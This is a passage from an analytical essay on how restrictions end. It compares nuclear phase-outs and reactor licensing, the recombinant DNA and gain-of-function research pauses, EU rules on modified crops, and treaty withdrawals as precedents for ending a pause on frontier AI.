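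A restart would need much more than a majority. *Stopp des Rückbaus und anschließende Wiederinbetriebnahme der Kernkraftwerke* (Rothweiler and Boutakoglou, 2026), a motion from the AfD in Baden-Württemberg, called on the state to seek the suspension of a clause of the Atomic Energy Act and revoke the dismantling permits for two reactors. *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports a June 2026 letter in which a group of former plant managers also called for simpler rules for new permits, incentives to invest and a publicity campaign. They thought a restart was still technically feasible, partly because plants of German design still run abroad. They acknowledged that the present operators had no interest in a restart, but thought that only the law held back other investors.

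The cost of a restart is disputed. The managers relied on a study by the Radiant Energy Group and a German pro-nuclear association, which found that up to fourteen reactors could run again. *Aktueller Stand des Rückbaus deutscher Kernkraftwerke* (Schmidt, Holm and colleagues, 2026), a list of parliamentary questions from the AfD, gives Radiant's figures as 12 gigawatts for about €19 billion. At some €1,600 per kilowatt, that would be far cheaper than any recent Western reactor. The Greens called the group's work pseudoscientific and said a restart would in effect be a new build. According to the newspaper taz, some Christian Democrats spoke of €10 billion, a figure that their own party's economics ministry dismissed as not serious. Parliament could test these claims by legalising a restart and seeing whether anyone applied, but the test would be less useful each year because there would be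 less left to restart.

The economics minister, Katherina Reiche, favours small modular reactors, which manufacturers would build largely in factories, but rejects a return to the old plants, according to *Der Atomausstieg als strategischer Fehler* (Peters and Klute, 2026). Specialists in her own ministry doubt that these reactors are ready for the market, according to ntv's *Reiches Fachleute zweifeln offenbar an Mini-AKW* (2026). *Vrací se Němci k jádru?*, in the Czech business paper Hospodářské noviny, still described the chance of new German reactors as minimal, even though attitudes had softened and Berlin wanted to buy a stake in an important nuclear company.

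In November 2026, Reiche planned to bring coal and oil plants back to the market for a limited time, according to *Reiche will Reserve-Kohlekraftwerke befristet zurückholen* (2026). She could do this because Germany keeps some of its old fossil-fuel plants in reserve. It did not keep its reactors in reserve, although for the first year or so after closure this would mainly have meant paying the owners to delay dismantling them.

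### Belgium, Sweden and Japan

Other countries abandoned their phase-outs while some of their reactors could still be kept running. Belgium passed a phase-out law in 2003 and repealed it in May 2025. To keep its two newest reactors running until 2035, it had to make a deal with their owner, Engie, in 2023. The state took a half share in the two reactors and capped what Engie would pay for nuclear waste. The other five reactors closed between 2022 and 2025, two of them after the repeal.

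Sweden decided after a referendum in 1980 to close all its reactors by 2010. It closed two, and in 2010 parliament voted to allow replacements for the rest. The owners then shut four more by the end of 2020 because they were losing money due to low electricity prices and, for some years, a special tax. By 2025, nobody had started building a new reactor.

Japan never banned nuclear power, but after Fukushima its reactors went offline one after another, and a new regulator required them to meet stricter standards before restarting. By the end of 2025, only fourteen of its 54 reactors were back, and the owners had decided not to restart about twenty. Local politicians and courts caused some of the delay. Japan's experience is the most relevant to a pause on AI that is meant to end, because the government wanted the reactors back from about 2014 and most of the plants were still standing. Even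 under those conditions, Japan had recovered only part of its nuclear capacity after more than a decade.

### How American reactors got their licences

Under the licensing system that grew out of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, an American utility needed a construction permit, which was based on a preliminary design, and an operating licence, which it applied for when the plant was nearly finished. Regulators could demand changes between the two, and opponents could seek a hearing at either stage. This system suited an industry whose designs were still developing, but a utility had to spend most of the money before it knew whether it could run the plant.

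Requirements multiplied in the 1970s. In 1971 a federal court ordered the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated reactors, to take environmental review far more seriously. In 1975 a worker checking for air leaks with a candle started a serious fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, and new fire rules followed. Congress moved regulation to a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), because the old commission had both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

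Better knowledge of the risks contributed too. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, describe how a major 1975 study went beyond the worst accidents that engineers expected and estimated the chances of less likely sequences of failures. They regard this as progress, and it was, but designers may also have to guard against each sequence that analysts identify. Similarly, research during an AI pause might reveal more ways for a system to go wrong, and so add conditions for ending the pause.

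In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Little radiation escaped, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued no full-power operating licences for more than a year and then required changes to control rooms, training and equipment. It also required evacuation plans, which gave local governments close to a veto. Suffolk County in New York decided that nobody could safely evacuate the area around the new Shoreham plant and refused to take part in planning. The plant cost about $6 billion. Its owner agreed to hand it over to the state for one dollar, and it never sold electricity commercially.

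### Why construction became so expensive

People on both sides of the nuclear debate agree that safety requirements raised costs, so part of their dispute is over whether the added safety was worth the money. Bernard Cohen, a physicist who supported nuclear power, calculated in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that between the early and late 1970s new requirements increased the steel in a plant of a given output by 41 percent and the piping by 50 percent. Charles Komanoff, a critic of the industry, found in *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) that the inflation-adjusted cost per unit of capacity of nuclear plants completed in the 1970s had more than doubled in seven years, while that of coal plants rose by about two thirds. He attributed much of the increase to regulators responding to real safety problems as the number of reactors grew. The anti-nuclear Umweltinstitut München (2026) similarly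 says that the lessons of past accidents have made new plants far more expensive than those of the 1980s, and it considers the safety requirements both indispensable and impossible to meet in practice.

The other explanation begins with slower growth in demand. In the early 1970s, American utilities expected electricity use to grow by about 7 percent a year, doubling every ten years. After the 1973 oil crisis, growth fell to less than half that rate, and utilities no longer needed many of the plants they had ordered. They cancelled dozens of reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island, so the accident and the rules that followed it can't have started the decline.

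Interest rates also rose sharply, and their effect is hard to separate from that of regulation. Suppose a plant costs $4 billion in labour and materials, and the utility borrows the money evenly over the construction period. If construction takes five years at 5 percent interest, the total cost on completion is about $4.5 billion. If it takes twelve years at the same rate, or five years at 12 percent, the total is about $5.4 billion. If it takes twelve years at 12 percent, the total is about $8.5 billion. A longer build or a higher rate alone adds about $0.9 billion, but together they add $4 billion. About $2.2 billion of that arises only when both occur, so there is no correct way to divide it between the regulator and the central bank.

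Studies of construction costs often leave out interest and report what are called overnight costs. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) gives overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. American costs began to climb for reactors started in the late 1960s, a decade before Three Mile Island, but South Korean costs fell over time, so rising costs are not inherent in the technology. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler replied in 2017 that the study masked the true cost of construction and that including early demonstration reactors was misleading. The first criticism matters here because overnight costs leave out much of the expense that delays add.

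Poor management explains a surprising amount of the rise in American reactor costs. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) breaks these costs down by component. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as supervising workers. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules accounted for only part of that increase. But regulators who keep changing the requirements also create work for supervisors, so some of the indirect expense may be due to regulation.

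*Nuclear reactors' construction costs* (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2015) compares France with the United States, using expected electricity demand to help separate the effect of long construction times from their causes. It finds that builders learned from experience only when the same engineering firm repeated a similar design. France built a few standard designs for one national utility, while America's many utilities ordered from several suppliers, a difference that owes little to safety rules. Overall, the evidence suggests that regulation made American reactors considerably more expensive but probably would not have stopped orders if demand had kept growing at 7 percent.

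### Reforming the licence

In 1989 the NRC tried to solve the problem of the two approvals by creating a combined licence. Under it, a company settles nearly all safety questions before construction and may run the finished plant if it passes specified tests. The reform helps test whether licensing was the main obstacle. The NRC later approved fourteen reactors this way, and utilities completed two of them, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. These started seven years late and cost about $35 billion, roughly $16,000 per kilowatt and more than double the original estimate. In South Carolina, the owners of two similar reactors abandoned them in 2017 after spending around $9 billion.

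Regulation still played some part at Vogtle, since a new rule about aircraft impacts forced a late change to the reactor's outer shell. But the builders had started work without a finished design, and many of them had never built a reactor. The country had completed hardly any since the early 1990s, and licensing reform did not bring back the skills the industry had lost.

Congress tried again with the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, which passed the Senate 88 to 2. It cut review fees for developers of advanced reactors and required the NRC to rewrite its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump went further with an executive order requiring the NRC to decide on new reactors within eighteen months and to finish a complete revision of its rules by November 2026. The order also required it to reconsider two long-standing principles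 of radiation protection. One is the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that even the smallest dose adds some risk of cancer. The other is that operators must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are already below the legal limit. Critics of the second principle say it has no natural stopping point, since any cost saving makes further protection look affordable.

The NRC had already started granting permits for new kinds of reactor. It approved construction of Kairos Power's test reactor in Tennessee in December 2023, and by December 2025 its staff had finished the safety review of TerraPower's much larger plant in Wyoming, ahead of schedule. A permitted reactor still has to be built, however, and Vogtle's cost overruns are a reason to wait for the final costs before judging the new designs.

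Restarts have moved faster. The Palisades plant in Michigan closed in 2022, and its new owner had bought it to dismantle it. With a federal loan of $1.5 billion, the company decided to restart it instead, and the plant regained its operating status in August 2025, although its steam generators needed extensive repairs. Microsoft has agreed to buy twenty years of electricity from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which closed in 2019, and Google has a similar deal for the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. American owners may take up to sixty years to finish dismantling a plant, so many closed reactors stay largely intact for a long time. These three also closed for commercial reasons, and a plant that closed because of low electricity prices can reopen if a buyer will pay more.

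### The objection that AI is now loosening nuclear safety

Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, think AI companies' demand for electricity to run their data centres is weakening nuclear regulation. They say the companies want 5 to 50 extra gigawatts from nuclear power by 2028, while a conventional reactor supplies about one gigawatt and often takes ten to twenty years to develop. This gap creates pressure for shortcuts. They object that officials are reconsidering the two radiation principles without well-tested replacements, and that companies want to use language models to write licensing documents, where a small mistake could have catastrophic consequences. They also fear that an accident could permanently destroy public trust in nuclear power, just when it could help with climate change.

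Just Security's *Nuclear-Powered AI* adds that the administration is moving licensing powers to the Department of Energy, which promotes nuclear power, and so may recreate the conflict of interest that Congress removed in 1975. It also warns of a "deregulatory ratchet", the reverse of the usual regulatory one, in which each independent review that still causes delay becomes the next to be removed. The essay accepts that some environmental reviews take too long and that new reactors would help the climate, but objects to how the administration is carrying out the reform.

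The timing of the reforms supports the critics, although supporters may be right that some of the old radiation limits were stricter than the evidence required. The case against the linear no-threshold model is decades old, and the government took it up when some of the world's richest companies needed electricity. A restriction can thus last for forty years and then loosen quickly once rich companies want what it limits, with little new evidence about the danger.

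### What carries over to AI

The German moratorium is the clearest warning for anyone who proposes a short pause on AI. It had an end date and a technical review, but both became irrelevant within three months because, while the reactors were off, the government decided to phase out nuclear power. A pause on frontier training would give a legislature a similar chance to make restrictions permanent, especially if the pause followed an accident.

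AI could see a dispute like the one over the reactors that closed in 2021. If a government tightens its standards during a pause, developers will have to meet the new standards to resume, even though they could have continued under the old ones if they hadn't stopped. Japan's reactors faced this requirement, and many never restarted. AI developers could also lose working skills, as happened at Vogtle, but training runs take months, so engineers would get far more practice in a few years than reactor builders do.

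Other features of nuclear power suggest that restrictions on it are harder to reverse than restrictions on AI would be. A company that stops training models does not have to destroy them or spend fourteen years clearing radioactive material from its site. Its chips would be out of date after a long halt, but it would have replaced them within several years anyway. A reactor also takes decades to earn back its cost. Several new governments may take office in that time, and the policy may change again, as it did in Germany between 2010 and 2011. An AI developer could hope to profit from a repeal before the next election, so it would have more reason than a reactor owner to resume work.

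Demand is probably the most important difference. American utilities gave up on reactors when they had more generating capacity than they needed, whereas AI companies would have customers waiting when a pause began. The companies would therefore be less likely to lose interest, as PreussenElektra did, and more likely to press for an early end to the pause.

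## Genetic engineering: research moratoria and the European rules on modified crops

The physical obstacles that made Germany's nuclear exit hard to reverse, such as dismantled power stations, mostly don't arise in genetic engineering, because a laboratory that gives up an experiment can usually return to it within months. American biologists shed most of their restrictions on gene splicing within about eight years of proposing the first ones. The European Union, by contrast, has approved only one new modified crop for planting since 1998, and a court later annulled that approval.

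### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by splicing together DNA from different species. Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) traces the first conference on these risks, in 1973, to her plan.

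In July 1974 a committee under Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance. The letter had no legal force, but scientists seem to have followed it. About 150 of them met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide whether the pause should end.

Participants at the Asilomar conference ended most of the moratorium on recombinant DNA research. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sorted experiments into four levels of risk, each with its own precautions. At the lowest level, researchers only had to follow the practices of a good clinical laboratory, such as wearing a lab coat and not eating at the bench. At the highest, they needed air locks, showers on the way out and bacteria that could barely survive outside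 the laboratory. A few experiments remained off limits, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The participants called these categories "interim assignments" and said scientists should revise them in either direction as they learned more.

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines along the same lines. According to the NIH's announcement (1976), they applied to its own laboratories and those of everyone it funded.

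Loosening the guidelines took much longer than writing them. Donald Fredrickson, who directed the agency at the time, admits in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the guidelines clearly needed revision within six months but stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years. The agency had promised frequent revisions without setting a procedure for making them, so opponents could attack how it made any change. Its advisory committee began redrafting in January 1977. The new text then went through two rounds of public hearings, an environmental assessment and a review by government lawyers. Opponents also went to court in May 1977. In one lawsuit they sought to stop all recombinant DNA research, and in another they sought to stop an experiment that would have measured the risk.

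In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, also asked for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments. The council extended the halt, then lifted it in February 1977 after a panel of residents spent months questioning scientists and recommended that the experiments go ahead with a few extra safeguards.

The revised national guidelines took effect in January 1979. They exempted many experiments, relaxed the precautions for others, and this time included a procedure for further changes. Officials then loosened the rules quickly. The Congressional Research Service (1982) records two rounds of relaxation in 1980. The first concerned *E. coli* K-12, the laboratory strain used in about 80 percent of all studies. Many scientists working with it no longer had to notify the NIH of their experiments. In July 1981 the advisory committee voted to exempt work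 with that strain.

LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the committee, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the committee had essentially finished its task by about 1982. He thinks the episode delayed the research by two or three years at most. He has some reason to judge the committee kindly, having served on it, but biologists who resented the rules at the time have not given a much larger estimate.

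### What made the loosening possible

The researchers and the rule-makers belonged to a small community where many people knew one another. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out that individual scientists organised Asilomar, whereas states negotiated the biological weapons treaty that took effect a month later. The scientists had proposed the restrictions themselves, so they could say they had been too cautious without seeming to attack someone else's safety rules. By 1980 some of Asilomar's organisers wanted to turn what remained of the guidelines into a voluntary code.

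Members of Congress introduced twelve bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978, some with heavy penalties. Scientists lobbied hard against them, and none became law. If one had, biologists would have needed another act of Congress to loosen it, at a time when some environmental groups were campaigning against the research. Fredrickson had avoided copying the procedures of the regulatory agencies because he feared that rigid rules could not keep up with the evidence. His guidelines were rigid for a while anyway, but his agency could loosen them itself.

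The main fear, that a harmless gut bacterium carrying foreign DNA might start an epidemic, was narrow enough for experiments to help test it. Specialists in infectious disease, whom the molecular biologists had largely neglected to consult before 1976, thought *E. coli* K-12 was very unlikely to become an epidemic pathogen because it survives poorly in the gut. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin tested a bad case directly, in an experiment that one of the lawsuits had tried to stop. They put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into the bacteria and gave them to mice. In results published in 1979, bacteria carrying the viral DNA on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, did not infect the animals.

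The graded rules helped by letting most research continue, so scientists gained experience with lower-risk experiments while the riskier ones waited. But in the preface to his memoir, Fredrickson complains that the Asilomar rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks", because some of the experiments needed to measure a danger fell into the most restricted categories. Robin Hanson makes the same objection to a ban on powerful AI. In biology, the restrictions delayed measurement of the risks by a few years, but a complete ban could easily have delayed it longer or prevented it.

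By 1978 there was also a product to look forward to, since scientists had got bacteria to make human insulin.

Some restrictions outlived the laboratory rules. The 1976 guidelines prohibited researchers from releasing modified organisms outdoors. In 1982 scientists in California applied to spray plants with bacteria altered to reduce frost damage. The NIH committee approved the plan in 1983, a judge blocked it in 1984, and the first such test took place in 1987. The committee survived by taking on gene therapy, and the NIH replaced it only in 2019. Its survival partly fits Higgs's theory that institutions created in an emergency outlast it, although the committee spent much of its first decade removing rules.

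### The pause on gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities, and the controversial kind makes a virus deadlier or easier to catch. In 2011 two teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, whose airways resemble ours. In January 2012 flu researchers announced a voluntary sixty-day pause in such work, but it lasted a year.

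In October 2014, after a series of accidents at federal laboratories, the Obama administration stopped funding new experiments that it expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. It also asked scientists to suspend any such experiments they had already begun. About twenty projects stopped, and the NIH let roughly half of them resume before the pause ended.

The administration promised to keep the pause until it had adopted a policy on such research. Lifting the pause did not require anyone to show that the experiments were safe, which would have been difficult because experts disagreed widely about the danger. The epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that a year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret studies, calculated that his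 own kind of research would start one less than once in 33 billion years. These figures differ by a factor of at least three million. An experiment on mice can't settle this dispute, because the dispute is about the chance of a rare accident followed by a chain of infections.

The government commissioned a long study of risks and benefits, took advice from a biosecurity board, and lifted the pause in December 2017, after a little over three years. In its place, a health department panel would review proposals likely to create enhanced pandemic pathogens before the NIH funded them. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first few years, and critics complained about its secrecy.

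The dispute returned with COVID-19 and the still-unproven suspicion that the virus had come from a laboratory in Wuhan. The Biden administration wrote a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered a new pause on federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which he defined to cover more than the three viruses covered by the 2014 pause, and told officials to replace the Biden policy within 120 days. That deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy.

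The first pause ended when officials met an achievable procedural test, even though there was still no agreement about the risk. Because that disagreement remained, a later administration could restore the restriction with a single order. A pause on funding is easy to impose and lift, and it may keep changing with the party in power. Any laboratory planning five years of work would find that almost as discouraging as a ban.

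### Europe's unofficial halt on crop approvals

The European Union approved several modified crops in the 1990s, but public opinion turned against them and approvals stopped after October 1998. In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block further approvals until the EU had rules for labelling modified food and tracing it to its source. Applications stalled, although no law imposed a moratorium.

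The governments got the labelling and tracing rules in 2003. In May 2004 the European Commission, the EU's executive, approved imports of a modified sweetcorn, which formally ended the halt. By then the United States, Canada and Argentina had complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In September 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the EU had in fact operated a general moratorium between June 1999 and August 2003, and that this had caused "undue delay" in breach of trade rules. It also found that bans in six member states lacked proper risk assessments. The panel did not decide whether modified crops were safe, and it left the EU's approval system in place.

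The ruling did little to help anyone sell modified seed in Europe. The moratorium it condemned had already ended, and France and Germany soon banned MON810, an insect-resistant maize that the EU had approved. MON810 is the only modified crop that European farmers now grow commercially, nearly all of it in Spain and a little in Portugal. Farmers planted about 150,000 hectares in 2013 and roughly a third of that a decade later, when it made up well under 1 percent of the EU's maize.

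The one crop approved since 1998 was Amflora, a potato with altered starch for industrial use. Its developer, BASF, waited about 14 years for approval, which came in 2010. In 2012 the company gave up selling modified crops in Europe and moved its plant science headquarters to North Carolina. In 2013 an EU court annulled the approval because the Commission had broken its own procedure.

Law may not be the only reason Europe grows so few modified crops. The coalition now suing over the EU's newest rules says that almost none have been grown there because consumers and the market opposed them. It makes this claim in *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*, a statement on the site of GMWatch, which campaigns against modified crops. The coalition has an interest in saying so, but it is probably partly right. A supermarket that expects its customers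 to avoid a labelled product won't stock it, and then farmers have little reason to want the seed.

### How the vote produces a deadlock

When a company applies to sell a modified crop, the European Food Safety Authority assesses the risk, and the Commission drafts a decision and puts it to a committee of member states. Since 2014 the committee has needed 55 percent of the states, representing 65 percent of the population, to either approve or reject the draft. Abstentions count towards neither majority.

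If twelve states with 45 percent of the population vote for a crop, nine states with 30 percent vote against it, and the remaining six abstain, the committee has neither approved nor rejected the crop. The draft then goes to an appeal committee, where the same governments usually vote the same way. Abstaining can help ministers avoid blame from environmental groups for approving the crop or from farmers for opposing it.

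After the second deadlock, the Commission may approve the crop on its own authority. It regularly does this for imports, because European livestock eat tens of millions of tonnes of soya a year, much of it modified. For seed to be planted in Europe, it has usually made no decision. In 2001, for example, a company applied for approval for farmers to grow a type of maize called 1507, and the food safety authority found no reason to refuse. In 2013 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had unlawfully failed to act. When ministers discussed the maize the following February, nineteen of the 28 governments opposed it, five supported it and four abstained. Under the voting weights of the time, that was not enough to reject it. The Commission said it was legally obliged to approve the maize but did not approve it.

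In 2015 the EU tried to break the deadlock by letting each country ban cultivation on its own territory, for reasons such as farm policy or land use as well as safety. In theory, governments that could ban a crop at home would stop objecting to its cultivation elsewhere. Seventeen countries, and four regions of two others, opted out within months. But hostile governments kept withholding their votes, so the reform added national bans without removing the EU-level restrictions. The EU has approved no new crop for planting since.

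### New genomic techniques

The EU has been more willing to free new genomic techniques from its rules on modified crops than to loosen those rules for older methods. The new techniques, such as CRISPR, change a plant's own DNA at a chosen spot or insert DNA from a plant it could have bred with. They need not leave any DNA from an unrelated species in the plant.

The EU's law on modified organisms dates from 2001, before gene editing was in use. It exempted older forms of mutagenesis, in which breeders use radiation or chemicals to cause many random mutations and keep the useful ones. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the exemption covered only techniques with a long safety record. Gene-edited plants therefore fell under the full law, although they have far fewer mutations than the exempt plants. The court's reading of the 2001 law extended the restriction to a new technology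 without a vote by legislators.

Legislators then took eight years to undo the effect of that ruling. Governments asked the Commission for a study in 2019, and the Commission proposed a new law in July 2023, but disagreement over patents delayed it. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on 3 December 2025, according to the Slovenian government's *Slovenia not in favour of the agreement on the proposal* (2025).

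The minutes of the Council of the EU show that the member states adopted the text in April 2026, with six voting against and Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstaining. On recent population figures, the eighteen states in favour represented about 66 percent of the EU's population, just above the 65 percent required. If Sweden had abstained, the reform would have failed and the 2001 rules would have stayed in force. The European Parliament approved the reform in June by 431 votes to 201, according to Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* (2026).

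The new law divides gene-edited plants into two categories (European Parliament, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed*, 2026). Category 1 covers plants whose genetic changes are limited in number and type and could also have come from conventional breeding. These plants are exempt from the law on genetically modified organisms, but developers must still have the plants' status verified and enter them in a public database. Seed bags need a label, but food made from the plants does not.

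| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the plant | Few, and possible in conventional breeding | More extensive or complex |
| Approval | Check of status | Risk assessment and authorisation |
| Labels | Seed only | Full labelling and tracing |
| National bans on growing | No | Yes |
| Organic farming | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Plants that tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide go into category 2 however small the edit. These two traits made modified crops profitable elsewhere, so the reform leaves out the products critics most dislike. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2024), in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*, point out that the law also provides no route for edited animals or microorganisms. Crops containing genes from unrelated species stay under the 2001 rules. In *Review 606*, GMWatch notes with some satisfaction that the industry has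 not managed to roll back the restrictions on existing modified organisms.

According to the European Commission's timetable, the law came into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028. Until then the old rules cover every gene-edited plant, and the Commission still has to write the detailed procedures. The Court of Justice might annul the law before it applies. Slovakia has asked the court to do so, and a German organic breeding association and its allies have brought a separate case, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, said no evidence supported the assurance that the plants were nothing to worry about (TASR, *PM Fico*). The lawsuits do not suspend the law unless a judge orders it.

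Even if the law survives, the Commission can move the boundary of category 1 in either direction as new evidence appears. Verfassungsblog (2026), a forum for legal scholars, objects that the boundary already has a "thin scientific basis". That objection could support either looser or tighter rules.

England, outside the EU, passed its own law in 2023 to lift restrictions on gene-edited plants. HGF Law's *Precision-Bred Plants* (2026) explains that, under a new agreement with the EU, England will replace that system with the EU's in October 2029. Breeders with English approval will then have to obtain EU status or withdraw their products. A country can evidently lift a restriction before its neighbours do and later decide that access to their market matters more.

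### Golden Rice

Golden Rice shows how a court can restore a restriction after regulators have lifted it. In 2000, the scientists Ingo Potrykus and Peter Beyer announced that they had added genes to rice so that the grain produced beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. They wanted to prevent the blindness and death that vitamin A deficiency causes among poor children. Breeding, trials and regulatory review took two decades before any country let farmers grow it.

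The Philippines approved the rice as food in December 2019 and for commercial planting in July 2021, and farmers began growing it the next year. Greenpeace, a Filipino farmers' network and others then petitioned the courts, and in April 2024 the Court of Appeals revoked the planting permit. The court relied on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay protection. It halted planting until government agencies submitted proof that the rice was safe and that they had met every legal requirement. Regulators in the United States, Canada and Australia had already found the rice safe to eat, but the judges thought scientists still disagreed.

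Regulation can't account for all of the delay to Golden Rice, however many deaths that delay has caused, because the first version contained too little beta-carotene and some later lines yielded poorly. But the ruling shows how a demand for proof can prolong a restriction. Matthew Barnett feared that nobody could prove an AI system safe. Golden Rice satisfied the regulators but not the judges, and an opponent needed to persuade only one of the two.

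In December 2015 the Supreme Court of the Philippines stopped field trials of a modified aubergine and struck down the government's rules on modified crops. It withdrew the decision seven months later because the trials had already finished, which made the case moot.

### Why some restrictions ended sooner

The NIH could change its own guidelines, and most of the people who had to follow them wanted it to. The European Commission has a similar power over modified crops. It has used that power to approve crops for animal feed, which farmers need, but has left applications for seed undecided. The formal procedure for easing restrictions is the same in both cases, so the different results seem to come from demand. Biologists knew exactly which experiments the guidelines were stopping. European shoppers would not notice any difference in insect-resistant maize, and there were few farmers outside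 Spain who might have gained from it.

Evidence of safety did less to loosen restrictions in Europe than it had in American laboratories. In 2010 the Commission summarised 130 research projects and concluded that modified crops are not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones, but votes on approving them hardly changed. Many opponents also object to patents on seed and the power of large companies, or want to keep organic farms free of modified plants, and feeding trials could not resolve those objections. The EU relaxed its rules only when breeders offered a technique that it could treat as different from earlier genetic modification.

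On this evidence, a pause on frontier AI would be easier to end if one agency could revise it gradually and if people supported it because of a specific danger that researchers could test for. AI has the demand that modified crops lacked in Europe. But people who support a pause for other reasons, as Matthew Barnett thought some might, could keep supporting it after researchers had solved the safety problem. Legislators might then exempt some new kind of AI system while keeping the old limits on everything else, as the EU did with plants.

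The dangers that worry AI researchers most also resemble those of gain-of-function research more than those of *E. coli* K-12, because they involve rare disasters that a safe experiment can't rule out. Officials could still end an AI pause the way they ended the one on virus research, by adopting a policy while experts disagreed. The next serious accident, or even the suspicion of one, would then probably bring the pause back.

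## How international bans and arms treaties end

The American pause on virus research ended when one government adopted a new policy, but a worldwide ban on frontier training would probably rest on a treaty. One member can leave a treaty while the others stay in it, or the members can repeal it together or let it expire. One of these routes may be much easier than another. Any country could opt out of the whaling moratorium, but nobody has managed to lift it in forty years.

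### How a state leaves a treaty

Most treaties say how a member may leave. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, sorted these clauses into six types. Some let a state leave at any time, others only after a set number of years or at fixed intervals, and the most common type requires advance notice. Hardly any require a reason, but those in arms treaties often do. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, a party could withdraw if "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its supreme interests, and it alone decided whether they had. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines requires a full explanation and six months' notice, and a state at war can't leave until the war is over.

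If a treaty has no exit clause, international law presumes that members can't leave unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. Some states have left anyway. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization around 1950. Helfer notes that they returned within a few years and accepted the fiction that they had only paused their participation.

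A state can also loosen its obligations without leaving a treaty. It may attach a reservation when it joins, exempting itself from part of the treaty, or use an escape clause to suspend an obligation. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, examined a random sample of just over 200 agreements registered with the United Nations. Seventy percent had withdrawal clauses and 19 percent had escape clauses. Only thirteen had no withdrawal clause, no escape clause and no limit on their duration.

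Fixed terms are also normal. According to *(Re)discovering the continent*, the first chapter of the same book, more than 80 percent of the economic agreements in the sample and just over half of the environmental ones had an end date. An earlier article by Koremenos, *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, found that governments use fixed terms more when the future is less certain. That pattern suggests an AI treaty should have a fixed term, but the draft treaty accompanying Yudkowsky and Soares's book does not.

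### How often states leave

Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, compared with 32,021 ratifications, or about one exit for every 21 entries. At least one state had withdrawn from only 191, or 3.5 percent, of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945. The share was higher for older treaties, at 14 percent of those concluded in the first five years after the war.

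These figures are a poor guide to how long a contested ban would last. Helfer left out treaties without an exit clause and treaties between two countries, which include most nuclear arms control agreements. He also did not count treaties that expired or that members secretly broke. Many of the exits he did count were administrative, such as a government leaving an old labour convention because it had ratified the replacement. The low rate may also mean that governments mostly sign treaties that require little of them.

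States that leave a treaty face modest consequences. Averell Schmidt argues in *Damaged Relations*, using a dataset of all treaties registered with the United Nations, that the other members afterwards ratify fewer agreements with the state that left. The treaty usually survives. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* finds that an international organization rarely collapses after one member leaves, but that several departures can end it.

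### Arms agreements that collapsed or expired

| Agreement | In effect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear test moratorium | 1958–1961 | The Soviet Union resumed testing, then the United States |
| ABM Treaty | 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew, accusing Russia of a breach |
| New START | 2011–2026 | Its term ran out |
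| Landmine ban | Since 1999 | Five states left; about 160 remain |
| Whaling moratorium | Since 1986 | In force, with three countries still hunting |
| Antarctic mining ban | Since 1998 | In force; members may call a review from 2048 |

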